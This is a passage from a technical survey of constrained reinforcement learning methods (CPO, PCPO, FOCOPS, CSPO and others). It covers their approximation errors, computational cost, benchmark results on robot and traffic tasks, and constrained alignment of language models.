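In practice, the reward lost to a safety margin also depends on the algorithm. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained simulated robots with a cost ceiling of 15 and again with a ceiling of 0, which is an extreme margin. They report "safe reward", which counts any episode with a violation as zero. On a task where a car drives in circles within a boundary, the stricter ceiling raised CPO's share of violation-free episodes from 54% to 99% but cut its safe reward from 8.3 to 0.96. The same change raised a Lagrangian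 method's share from 44% to 81% and its safe reward from 6.8 to 11. The angles between CPO's updates and the reward gradient suggest that with a ceiling of 0, CPO spent much of its training in the recovery step, which ignores reward.

### Predicted and actual changes

Wagner and colleagues also measured the errors from the linear and quadratic formulas. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, aims for zero cost and uses the same formulas as CPO and PCPO. It calculates the best reward step and the step that reduces cost the most, both within the trust region, and mixes them so that the estimated cost falls by at least 75% of the largest possible reduction. In the earlier example with a 0.30 violation, CPO's recovery step lowers the estimated cost by 0.20 and the reward by 0.12, while SB-TRPO's mixed step lowers them by 0.15 and 0.07. They avoid the exact solution because they consider it numerically fragile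 when $H$ is large or ill-conditioned.

The paper compares the changes the formulas predicted for an update with the changes calculated after applying it, using the same samples both times. The linear formula predicted the improvement in cost accurately and underestimated the improvement in reward. The quadratic formula overestimated the KL divergence, so updates stayed closer to the old policy than the limit required. The paper shows the sizes of these errors only in histograms and describes just their direction in words.

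These results are reassuring about small steps, since both measured errors are on the cautious side. But the comparison reuses the same samples and advantage estimates, so it leaves out sampling error, critic bias and the new situations that the updated policy will encounter. It also covers only steps inside the trust region, whereas PCPO leaves the trust region when it corrects a large shortfall. The omitted errors may well be larger than the measured ones. On the harder robot tasks, no method came close to eliminating violations, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to rare cost signals and gradient noise from finite samples.

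Software usually damps an ill-conditioned $H$ by adding a small constant to its diagonal. These experiments used 0.1 for CPO and PCPO. If $H$ has the value 0.001 in some direction, the algorithm divides by 0.101 instead, and the step in that direction becomes about 100 times shorter. This keeps noise from dominating the update, but the result is no longer the exact KL projection. Damping also inflates the estimated KL divergence, which may partly explain the overestimate.

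### Errors in value estimates

SB-TRPO can calculate advantages from the costs it observes in each episode or from trained critics, and one experiment in the same paper compared the two. On a task where a car must reach a goal among hazards, switching to critics reduced the share of violation-free episodes from 66% to 40% and raised safe reward from 1.4 to 5.9, with the required cost reduction held at 75%. Raising the required reduction to 80% brought the share back up to 62%. On two other tasks, switching to critics changed the share by no more than three percentage points. An operator who changes only how the algorithm estimates advantages may therefore need to retune it to keep the same level of service.

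*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) objects to trust-region guarantees more generally. It argues that the bounds behind CPO and FOCOPS hold only near the current policy, that their accuracy depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and that they do not guarantee a safe update even late in training. The paper argues this from theory and does not measure it. The argument is sound for the algorithms as people use them, because with a fixed $\delta$ the worst-case formula doesn't tighten just because training has gone on longer.

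An alternative, ProSh, gives the agent a running budget of expected future cost. A critic estimates the lowest future cost possible after each action, and a shield replaces the agent's choice with the safest action just often enough to keep the expected cost within the budget. Suppose cost is the number of missed requests, the budget is 10, and the expected cost is 12 for the agent's choice and 2 for the safest action. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes the safest action with probability 0.2, since $0.8\times12+0.2\times2=10$.

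ProSh's bound on expected cost depends only on the critic's accuracy, not on the trust region. If the safest action leads to 5 missed requests instead of the number the critic predicted, the agent's expected number is 10.6, which exceeds its budget. The theory measures accuracy by the critic's largest error over all situations and actions, which would be about as hard for an operator to check as the constant $\epsilon_C$ in CPO's bound.

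### Testing candidate policies before accepting them

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) tests nearby policies instead of using a linear approximation of the service minimum. Its method, SCPO, doesn't need a gradient of the constraint. SCPO records recent parameter changes and the constraint values measured after each, then looks for the combination of these changes that meets the constraint and is closest to the plain gradient step. A smoothness bound limits how much the constraint can curve between the tested points.

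Suppose coverage is 92%, the floor is 90%, and a test of the full gradient step gives 88%. On a straight line, half the step would land exactly on the floor. If the smoothness bound allows for 1 point of curvature over the full step, SCPO instead chooses the largest fraction $\xi$ that satisfies

$$-2(1-\xi)+2\xi+(\xi+\xi^2)\le 0 .$$

The first two terms interpolate between a surplus of 2 points and a shortfall of 2 points. The bracket accounts for curvature, once for the tested step and once for the new one. The solution is $\xi\approx0.37$, so SCPO takes 37% of the step. It then tests the resulting policy and, if service falls below the floor, increases the curvature constant and tries again.

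The method needs a starting policy that already meets the constraint. If every update has a solution, all later policies also meet it, at least in the tested scenarios. Cao and colleagues start from a simple controller with proven stability and add a neural network whose output is initially zero. A dispatch service could start from a rule that accepts every request, provided its fleet can handle them. An agent whose service is already below the minimum cannot use the method directly.

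Cao and colleagues ran two small tests. In the first, a network had to fit a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the curve went beyond these limits. With SCPO, the network followed the curve where it could and stayed at the limit elsewhere, with no violations. Training with a fixed penalty did not keep the output within the limits, even though it could use the constraint's gradient. In the second test, a controller for a moving mass was trained to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The controller moved toward the expert's behavior but could still bring the mass to rest from the states where the original controller could.

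Both tests measure the constraint without noise, which a service can't do. The difference between two independent measurements of coverage, each from 400 requests, has a standard error of 2.1 points, about half the 4-point change made by the whole step in the example. Replaying the same recorded requests for both policies would reduce this noise, but this is only possible in a simulator. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that SCPO is conservative, because its projection only combines steps it has already tried.

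### Computing time

With $d$ parameters, $H$ has $d^2$ entries, so a policy network with 8,000 parameters, about the size in Wagner and colleagues' tests, has an $H$ with 64 million entries. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), inverting this matrix is the bottleneck, and practical programs avoid it with the conjugate gradient method. This method finds $H^{-1}\mathbf{g}$ by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by a vector, which a program can do without storing $H$. Each product takes roughly as long as a few gradient calculations. The time per product grows in proportion to $d$, as it does for a plain gradient step, but an ill-conditioned $H$ requires more products for the same accuracy. A line search adds more evaluations of the policy on the samples.

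FOCOPS and most Lagrangian methods use only plain gradient steps. Belouadah and colleagues accordingly describe CPO and PCPO as computationally demanding, and say their own first-order method adds little computation to a Lagrangian baseline. The published times for small networks do not match this description. Wagner and colleagues timed the updates after each batch of 20,000 steps on one robot task. They give no unit, so only the ratios between times are informative. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region algorithm on which CPO builds.

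| Method | Policy update | Critic passes (batch size) | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | conjugate gradients | 10 (128) | 5.7 |
| CPO | conjugate gradients | 10 (128) | 6.6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | conjugate gradients | 10 (128) | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | gradient steps | 40 (64) | 53.5 |
| PPO with multiplier | gradient steps | 40 (64) | 69.8 |
| CUP | gradient steps | 40 (64) | 84.6 |
| SB-TRPO with critics | conjugate gradients | 10 (128) | 8.1 |
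| SB-TRPO without critics | conjugate gradients | none | 0.26 |

The first-order methods took about 8 to 15 times as long as CPO and PCPO, probably mainly because their training schedule makes up to four times as many passes over the data, in batches half the size. The last two rows support this. Without critics, SB-TRPO took only 0.26, although it ran up to 50 conjugate gradient iterations for each of its two directions. The second-order calculation was therefore a small part of the total, and critic training took most of the time. PCPO, CPO and TRPO with a multiplier give the fairest comparison because they share the same settings. Their times differ by less than the variation in CPO's own times.

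### How cost grows with the number of floors

CPO and the KL version of PCPO need $H^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i$ for each floor's cost gradient $\mathbf{a}_i$, so ten districts with one floor each require 11 conjugate gradient solutions, including the one for reward. At 15 iterations each, that is 165 products with $H$, compared with 30 for a single floor. The L2 version of PCPO needs only the solution for reward because its projections use Euclidean distance. A Lagrangian method or FOCOPS can weight the costs by their multipliers, add them up, and calculate one gradient, but each floor adds a multiplier to learn.

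All of these methods also need a separate estimate of future cost for each service minimum. If each estimate comes from its own critic, training the critics may well take longer than computing the extra projections.

With many floors, the calculation can also become unstable. If two districts depend on the same vehicles and gain or lose service together, their cost gradients are nearly parallel, and small errors can change the multipliers a lot. Lim and Yoo (2026) address this in *LOCU* by changing coordinates. They prove that the best update is always a combination of $H^{-1}\mathbf{g}$ and the vectors $H^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i$, so a problem with ten floors has only 11 unknowns, however large the network. LOCU builds its coordinates from one representative of each nearly parallel group but still enforces every floor that could affect the update.

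It can ignore a floor whose slack is at least

$$\sqrt{2\delta\;\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}H^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i},$$

because no step inside the trust region can then reach the edge, according to the linear estimate. In the earlier two-parameter example this threshold is 0.2. A city where eight of ten districts are comfortably above their minimums would have two floors left to handle. The saving is smaller than it looks, because LOCU must calculate $H^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i$ for a floor before it can discard it.

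LOCU met every constraint in tests with narrow allowed regions and in tests with strongly interacting constraints, and its return fell by around 21% in both. The competing methods lost 26–49% in the first and 13–32% in the second, and often violated constraints. Lim and Yoo also criticize PCPO's repeated projections for shrinking the reward step as constraints are added. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable. In the earlier example with two floors, alternating projections cut the reward gain from 0.2 to 0.067, but no step that met both floors could have gained more.

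### Constraints on language models

Language models have billions of parameters, and their developers mostly use first-order methods. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as the standard algorithm and says TRPO is difficult to scale because it needs second-order information. PPO needs only ordinary gradients to limit how much the probability of each sampled token (a word or part of a word) can change.

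The usual way to enforce a constraint is with a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), practical algorithms typically alternate between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. Safe RLHF, an influential example, limits the expected harmfulness of a model's answers. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computing because the developer has to train a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit.

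No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model with a second-order projection onto a cost constraint, as CPO and the KL version of PCPO do for smaller networks. Some papers use parts of the idea for other purposes:

- *TROLL* (2025) projects the probabilities of each token onto a KL trust region, which limits change but sets no floor.
- *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the Fisher matrix to anticipate unstable updates.
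- *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects safety gradients onto directions that leave a model's general abilities intact.

The closest match is the first-order projection that Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use in *Beyond Average Safety* to fine-tune models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on example answers, without reinforcement learning. Their constraint resembles a coverage floor because it requires that the model's loss rise by no more than a set amount on at least 95% of safety examples. At each step, they project the gradient onto the linearized constraint using Euclidean distance. With the settings in their main experiments, the formula is the same as the L2 version of PCPO with a plain gradient as its reward step. They report better task performance and fewer safety regressions than with weighted penalties and other constrained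 methods.

Sampling error affects this method too, because it estimates the constraint from small batches. If 5% of examples have degraded too far, about 60% of batches of ten contain none of them. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer for this noise, similar to the margin above a coverage floor.

Time would be a larger obstacle to a second-order version than memory. For all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, the conjugate gradient method would need roughly 128 gigabytes for its working vectors at standard precision. But Entesari and Fazlyab use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only small matrices added to it. This leaves about 19 million parameters to adjust in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the vectors would fit into less than one gigabyte. At 15 iterations for each of two gradients, however, every update would need 30 products with $H$, and each product involves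 passes through the whole model.

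## Benchmark experiments comparing violations and reward

Approximation errors matter to an operator only if they make an agent exceed its constraint limit or earn less reward. Researchers usually measure both effects on simulated robots.

### Why the standard tests use robots

The benchmarks use simulated robots, which can fail millions of times without harming anyone, and give every method the same task. Each task has a reward, such as for reaching a goal, and a separate cost, such as 1 for every step in a forbidden area. With a ceiling on the total cost, the task is a CMDP, so any method for average floors can run on it unchanged. A common ceiling is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each step were a request and each unit of cost a missed request, this ceiling would be a coverage floor of 97.5%.

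These tests therefore give operators information they need about how closely a method keeps expected cost to an upper limit when it can only estimate that cost from samples. But an agent can usually meet the limit in a robot task by standing still, whereas a fleet that stood still would violate a service minimum. Meeting a minimum takes skill because the vehicles have to be in the right places, and the fleet may not have the capacity to serve everyone.

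Most benchmark tasks have a single constraint, so they don't test cases like a city with a separate service minimum for each district. A service may be easier than a robot task in one respect, because every request gives the agent information about coverage, while a robot may touch an obstacle only rarely.

### Safety Gym and the first tests of FOCOPS

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the field's first standard set of such tasks. *GUARD* (2023) builds directly on it, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) uses the same ceiling of 25. Ray, Achiam and Amodei reported the original experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Three robots (a simple one that moves in a plane, a car and a four-legged walker) had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each combination came in two versions, one with more hazards, for a total of 18 tasks. The simulator rearranged the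 obstacles at random before every episode so the agents could not memorize a route.

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task and divided its results by those of PPO trained without a constraint. In the table, excess cost is how far the cost is above the ceiling at the end of training, and the last column is the average cost per step over all of training. The "Lagrangian" versions of PPO and TRPO add a Lagrange multiplier.

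| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. This surprised the researchers, one of whom had led CPO's development, because CPO had done better than a Lagrangian method in its original experiments. They attribute the result to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder than earlier ones. They also left out the predictor of unsafe states that served as CPO's safety margin in 2017, so an operator who trains with a margin might see smaller violations.

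A constant prediction error would hurt CPO more than a Lagrangian method. Suppose each update raises the cost by 2 units more than CPO predicts. Once the cost is 2 above the ceiling, CPO plans a reduction of 2, the error cancels it, and the excess stays at 2. A Lagrange multiplier keeps growing while the cost is above the ceiling, so it eventually outweighs a constant error.

The Lagrangian methods gave up much of the reward to keep violations low. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of unconstrained PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5%. Their robots had learned to avoid hazards but not to do the task. Low violations achieved this way are poor evidence that the method could keep a service above its minimum. CPO earned 55% of the reward on these tasks, but its excess cost was 7% larger than the unconstrained agent's.

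Zhang and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result for CPO when they introduced FOCOPS in 2020. They set speed limits for six simulated robots, based on half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached, and trained each method with ten seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers). CPO finished below all six limits. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded four of them by 5% to 17%. FOCOPS slightly exceeded two, both within the margin of error, and earned the highest reward on five of the six tasks. CPO earned 42% to 91% as much reward as FOCOPS.

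In two more tasks, robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe region. All four methods finished close to the limit of 50, but FOCOPS earned about 2.5 times as much reward as CPO with one robot and 1.6 times as much with the other. CPO's low reward fits a remark by Wagner and colleagues that trying to stay feasible at every update often severely restricts the update's direction or makes the steps vanishingly small.

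The type of cost probably explains much of the disagreement about CPO's violations. When the cost depends on a robot's speed, a small change in the policy changes the cost only a little, so a linear estimate works well. In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is 0 or 1 and depends on where the obstacles happen to be. Coverage is between the two, because each request is either served or missed, but the average over many requests changes smoothly with the policy.

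The FOCOPS experiments did not include PCPO, which appeared at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues noted only that PCPO had not consistently outperformed CPO in the PCPO paper's experiments.

### Twelve methods on nine tasks

In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), with eleven existing methods, including CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five tasks had speed limits and four had hazards to avoid. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds and a constraint limit of 25.

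CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an immediate correction, designed to avoid the oscillation that a slowly adjusting multiplier causes. In effect, it replaces the multiplier $\nu$ with

$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,b)}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}},$$

where $b$ is the current violation, $\mathbf{a}$ is the cost gradient and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. Suppose $\nu=0.1$, $b=0.30$ and $\alpha=0.3$. If the gradient has length 1, the effective multiplier is 0.19. If it has length 0.5, the policy has to move farther to remove the same violation, and the effective multiplier rises to 0.46.

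The added term works like the proportional term of a PID controller, and its strength depends on how steeply the cost changes. It disappears once the policy is within the cost ceiling, so it leaves the optimum of the original problem unchanged. With $\alpha=0$, CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian.

The next table gives reward and then cost for four of the tasks, averaged over the last 100 of 500 training epochs. The averages exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Ant is a four-legged robot, Humanoid has two legs and Hopper has one, and each has a speed limit. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

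| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 |
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 |

On Ant, PCPO kept its cost well under the ceiling but earned only 55% as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned 3,056 at almost the same cost as PCPO, so caution about the ceiling can't explain the gap. PCPO's updates must have been less effective at raising reward. On Point Goal, PCPO exceeded the ceiling and still earned the least reward of the four methods. Projecting each update onto the estimated floor therefore did not guarantee that the policy would meet the constraint or be efficient.

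CPO kept to the ceiling on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded it on Hopper and on three of the four navigation tasks. On the fourth, its cost was 25.0, equal to the ceiling. It exceeded the ceiling most on Car Button, where a car must press the right buttons, with a cost of 33.3. If that cost were missed requests per thousand, coverage would be 96.7% instead of 97.5%, and a third more people would go unserved than the floor allows.

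FOCOPS did well on one task and poorly on several others. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned a reward of 2,871, 43% more than CSPO, and kept its cost under the ceiling at 20.3. On Point Goal it earned only 15.6, with a cost of 30.8, and on Car Goal its cost was 31.0. CUP's cost was slightly over the ceiling on Ant, at 26.6, and further over on Point Button, at 30.1. Its reward on Point Button was about a third of CSPO's.

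### How often methods violate the ceiling and how fast they recover

According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. For an agent that learns while serving real people, violations during training matter too. Belouadah and colleagues define three measures for them:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeds the ceiling, not counting the first 30% of training.
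- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back at or below the ceiling.
- Reward preservation is the reward after the recovery divided by the reward before it.

The table gives the average number of epochs above the ceiling per run, followed by the average time to safety in epochs.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
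| Point Goal | 66 / 3.1 | 112 / 7.1 | 215 / 21.5 | 98 / 9.3 |
| Point Button | 104 / 3.7 | 83 / 5.1 | 130 / 9.5 | 126 / 12.2 |
| Car Goal | 117 / 4.2 | 141 / 7.2 | 201 / 39.5 | 118 / 9.9 |
| Car Button | 116 / 4.5 | 214 / 11.8 | 210 / 11.4 | 161 / 10.4 |
| Ant | 123 / 5.2 | 122 / 14.0 | 150 / 24.0 | 125 / 21.4 |
| Humanoid | 101 / 4.9 | 140 / 9.7 | 79 / 8.1 | 36 / 6.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 / 8.2 | 110 / 26.3 | 117 / 35.7 | 90 / 30.5 |
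| Hopper | 13 / 2.3 | 83 / 20.7 | 111 / 14.1 | 91 / 23.7 |
| Swimmer | 20 / 4.4 | 28 / 8.7 | 50 / 77.5 | 94 / 38.5 |

If the counts cover the last 350 epochs, as the definition of violation frequency suggests, FOCOPS exceeded the ceiling 61% of the time on Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian 32% and CSPO 19%. An epoch has 20,000 steps, so with one request per step, a violation would last about 430,000 requests under FOCOPS and 62,000 under CSPO.

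FOCOPS and CUP both recovered more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian on six of the nine tasks, even though they end each update with a projection. This may be partly because PPO-Lagrangian was set to adjust its multiplier at a rate of 0.035, compared with 0.01 for FOCOPS and CUP. Raising that rate might speed up recovery, at the risk of larger swings.

CSPO recovered faster than the other three methods on every task, but it didn't always have the lowest violation rate. On Ant it exceeded the ceiling as often as PPO-Lagrangian, and on Humanoid almost three times as often as CUP. CSPO is designed to recover more slowly where the cost changes steeply, and on Humanoid its recovery took 2.3 epochs in the flattest regions and 6.2 in the steepest.

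Violation frequency, the share of epochs in which cost exceeds the ceiling, can mislead an operator. A method that holds its average cost exactly at the ceiling will exceed it in about half of all epochs by chance, and with a ceiling of 25, a cost of 25.1 counts the same as a cost of 60. The measure therefore favors methods that keep their average cost below the ceiling, which for a service means using more effort than the minimum requires.

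The reward preservation ratio is misleading when the reward is negative, as it is when the reward consists only of a one-point penalty for each unit of effort. If the reward falls from −100 to −120 during a recovery, the ratio is 1.2, which looks like an improvement. In the experiments, the ratio ranged only from 0.80 to 1.07 and barely distinguished the methods.

The counts also leave out CPO and PCPO, so they don't show whether policy-level projection violates a ceiling less often during training than a Lagrange multiplier does. In the Safety Gym experiments, CPO's average constraint cost over training was about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods.

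### Whether the ranking holds in other comparisons

Belouadah and colleagues compared their own method with its rivals, and chose $\alpha$ separately for the two families of tasks, 0.85 for speed limits and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic rule for setting $\alpha$ kept to the ceiling about as well but did not consistently improve reward. On Ant, Humanoid and Point Goal, the confidence intervals for the rewards of CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian overlap, so five seeds are too few to show that the correction raises reward there.

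The conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues is more favorable to CSPO than the paper. It compares CSPO with the best rival on six of the nine tasks and leaves out HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS earned more. For Hopper, it gives the best rival's reward as 1,559, although two rivals in the paper earned more while staying under the ceiling.

Other recent comparisons have the same weakness. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their own algorithm beats the baselines in both reward and constraint satisfaction on most tasks. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) propose C-TRPO in *Embedding Safety into RL*, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. In theory, this guarantees that the agent meets its constraints throughout training, but C-TRPO, like CPO, has to estimate which policies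 are safe. When Belouadah and colleagues tested it, its final cost exceeded the ceiling on three of the four navigation tasks and reached 34.8 on Car Button.

Two groups that tested PCPO as a rival method found similar rewards. It earned about 1,710 on Ant and 18.8 on Point Goal in the C-TRPO paper's results for individual tasks, and Belouadah and colleagues found 1,729 and 19.8. This agreement makes it unlikely that PCPO's low reward is an accident of one experiment, although both groups could have used an implementation with the same flaw.

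Results comparing FOCOPS with PPO-Lagrangian conflict. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for speed, has its own Point Goal task with three difficulty levels. Most of the constrained methods finished near a cost of 25, and FOCOPS earned the highest reward at every level. At the middle level, it earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, however, PPO-Lagrangian earned a higher reward than FOCOPS on Point Goal, at a lower cost.

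In *CRAX*, PPO without any constraint earned only 30.0 at the same level. An agent without a constraint can do everything a constrained agent can, so the lack of one can't explain why PPO earned less than half as much as FOCOPS. The gap must come from how the algorithms train, for example their settings or how they explore. Such differences can be larger than the effect an operator wants to measure, so a published ranking is a weak reason to choose one method over another. Tests on a simulator of the service, with equal tuning effort for each method, would be more informative.

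### Replacing, projecting or masking single actions

For action-level methods, a benchmark can compare reward alone, because a correct safety layer allows no violations. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare three ways to keep an agent to allowed actions:

- Replacement discards a forbidden action and substitutes an allowed one, either drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller.
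- Projection substitutes the nearest allowed action.
- Masking lets the agent choose only among allowed actions in the first place.

In the earlier example, each of three districts must receive at least 0.2 of the capacity, and the agent proposes (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). Projection changes this to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Replacement might use equal shares, whatever the agent proposed. With masking, the agent would decide only how to divide the 0.4 that remains after every district receives its minimum.

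All three methods need a model that covers everything that could happen after an action, because a safe action must also leave a safe way to continue. The check may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. Developers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable violations caused by others don't count. An operator could similarly exclude requests that go unserved because the police have closed a road.

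Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor, and none of the methods allowed a violation. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, although it is the simplest method and can ignore what the agent proposed. Performance improved further when they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the safety check intervened.

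Replacement may perform better because a randomly drawn replacement can come from anywhere in the allowed set. Projection always puts the corrected action on the set's boundary, so the agent explores less of the interior and is subject to action aliasing, where different proposed actions are corrected to the same one. In balancing tasks, the best actions tend to keep the system well away from its limits. For a service that saves effort, the best allocation often lies on the boundary, so replacement's advantage may not carry over to minimum service levels.

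The later results from Markgraf and colleagues and from Walter and colleagues, described above, do not include replacement, so the evidence for its lead comes from two balancing problems.

Projection has to solve an optimization problem at every step, and rounding can make a solvable problem appear to have no solution. Replacement with a backup controller avoids this weakness. For example, if two districts have minimums of 0.1 and 0.2 and the capacity is 0.3, exactly one split is allowed. But in standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 plus 0.2 is very slightly more than 0.3, so the minimums fail a strict check. Solvers allow small tolerances for this reason, but a program can still fail when the minimums use up nearly all the capacity. An operator who uses projection should therefore keep a precomputed allowed action for steps at which the solver finds no solution.

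## Simulated services with a floor on average service

Unlike many robots in benchmarks, an agent controlling simulated traffic or a mobile network can't meet its constraint by doing nothing. For example, if traffic lights never change, some drivers never get through. This makes these simulations closer to real services than the robot benchmarks are, but fewer researchers have used them to compare constrained methods.

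### Traffic lights and merging lanes

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two traffic tasks that reward the agent for moving as many vehicles as possible. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights in a network of crossing roads, and no light may stay red for more than 7 seconds in a row. Without this limit, the agent could keep the light green for a busy road and leave a side street waiting. In Bottleneck, the agent controls a group of self-driving vehicles where traffic merges, and human-driven vehicles may travel at low speed for at most 10 seconds. The project page by Yang, Rosca and colleagues, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO)*, describes the aim as fairness among all drivers.

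| Setting | Grid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the situation | 156 | 141 |
| Numbers in each action | 4 | 20 |
| Neurons in the two hidden layers | 16 and 16 | 50 and 25 |
| Steps per episode | 400 | 500 |
| Steps of new data per update | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Ceiling on violations | 0 | 0 |

Each method had five training runs, with a trust region of $\delta=0.0001$ and a discount factor of 0.999. The cost ceiling of zero rules out practically every violation, so these tasks are stricter than most floors on average service. It also removes the bias from discounting, because a total of zero leaves no costs to discount.

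PCPO had 85.15% less violation than CPO on Grid and 5.42 times less on Bottleneck, or about 15% and 18% of CPO's violation. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the complexity of the behavior and the nonconvex constraint set. As in the Safety Gym experiments, CPO ran without its safety margin.

On Grid, the KL version of PCPO violated the limit more often than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix. They had limited the conjugate gradient method to 10 iterations, which gave a poor estimate of the direction that reduces cost. With 20 iterations, the estimate improved and the violations fell. The L2 version doesn't use the Fisher matrix in its projection, and it accumulated fewer violations than the KL version on both traffic tasks. Yang and colleagues don't specify which version the figures of 85.15% and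 5.42 are for.

### The robot tasks and the headline figure

The other two tasks come from the original CPO experiments. In Gather, a robot collects green apples but may pick up only a few red fruits. In Circle, it earns reward for moving along a wide circle but has to stay within a narrower region. Yang and colleagues ran both tasks with a simple point robot and a four-legged one. With the point robot, CPO accumulated 66 times as many violations as PCPO on Circle and 15 times as many on Gather, for the same improvement in reward.

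Yang and colleagues report that, averaged over their tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. Results differed between tasks in ways that matter for a service. PCPO earned more reward than CPO for the same number of accumulated violations on five of the six combinations of task and robot, but not on Grid. The better projection also varied. When the robot tasks were tightened by setting the ceiling to zero and shrinking the safe area, the KL version did best, while the L2 version got stuck at a low reward on Gather.

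Another test is more encouraging for small services. Yang and colleagues cut the data for each update to 500 steps, 1% of the original amount. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO on both.

Two of the methods in the experiments penalize constraint violations, one with a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training and the other with a fixed coefficient. On the point-robot tasks, constraint values fluctuated and reward was low with the adjusted multiplier, and the fixed coefficient took a lot of effort to choose. Yang and colleagues left both methods out of the traffic results "for clarity". The traffic results therefore compare PCPO with CPO and TRPO, and don't show whether projection works better than a multiplier.

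### Later tests on the same roads

Agnihotri and colleagues did include Lagrangian methods when they tested ACPO, their variant of CPO for long-run averages. They used smaller versions of the traffic tasks, with states described by 96 numbers in Grid and 71 in Bottleneck. They added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and to ATRPO, a trust-region method for long-run averages, and trained every method five times. On both traffic tasks, the two Lagrangian methods got the least reward and still did not meet the constraint. CPO and PCPO got more reward than the Lagrangian methods but less than ACPO.

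This is some evidence for trust-region methods on traffic tasks, but it comes from researchers testing their own algorithm. A Lagrangian method can also fail because of a poor starting multiplier or step size. ACPO had more violations on the traffic tasks than on the simple Gather task. Like most of the robot benchmarks, these tests used only one constraint per task.

They also evaluated each policy by always taking its most likely action, which can change the level of service. For example, an agent that meets a 90% floor by accepting each request with probability 0.9 would accept every request during evaluation, showing 100% coverage and more effort than the trained policy uses.

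Their robot results suggest that PCPO's advantage over CPO isn't reliable. On Gather with the point robot, ACPO earned 52.5% more than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO, so PCPO earned about 12% more than CPO. With the four-legged robot, ACPO earned 41.1% more than CPO and 61.5% more than PCPO, so CPO earned about 14% more than PCPO.

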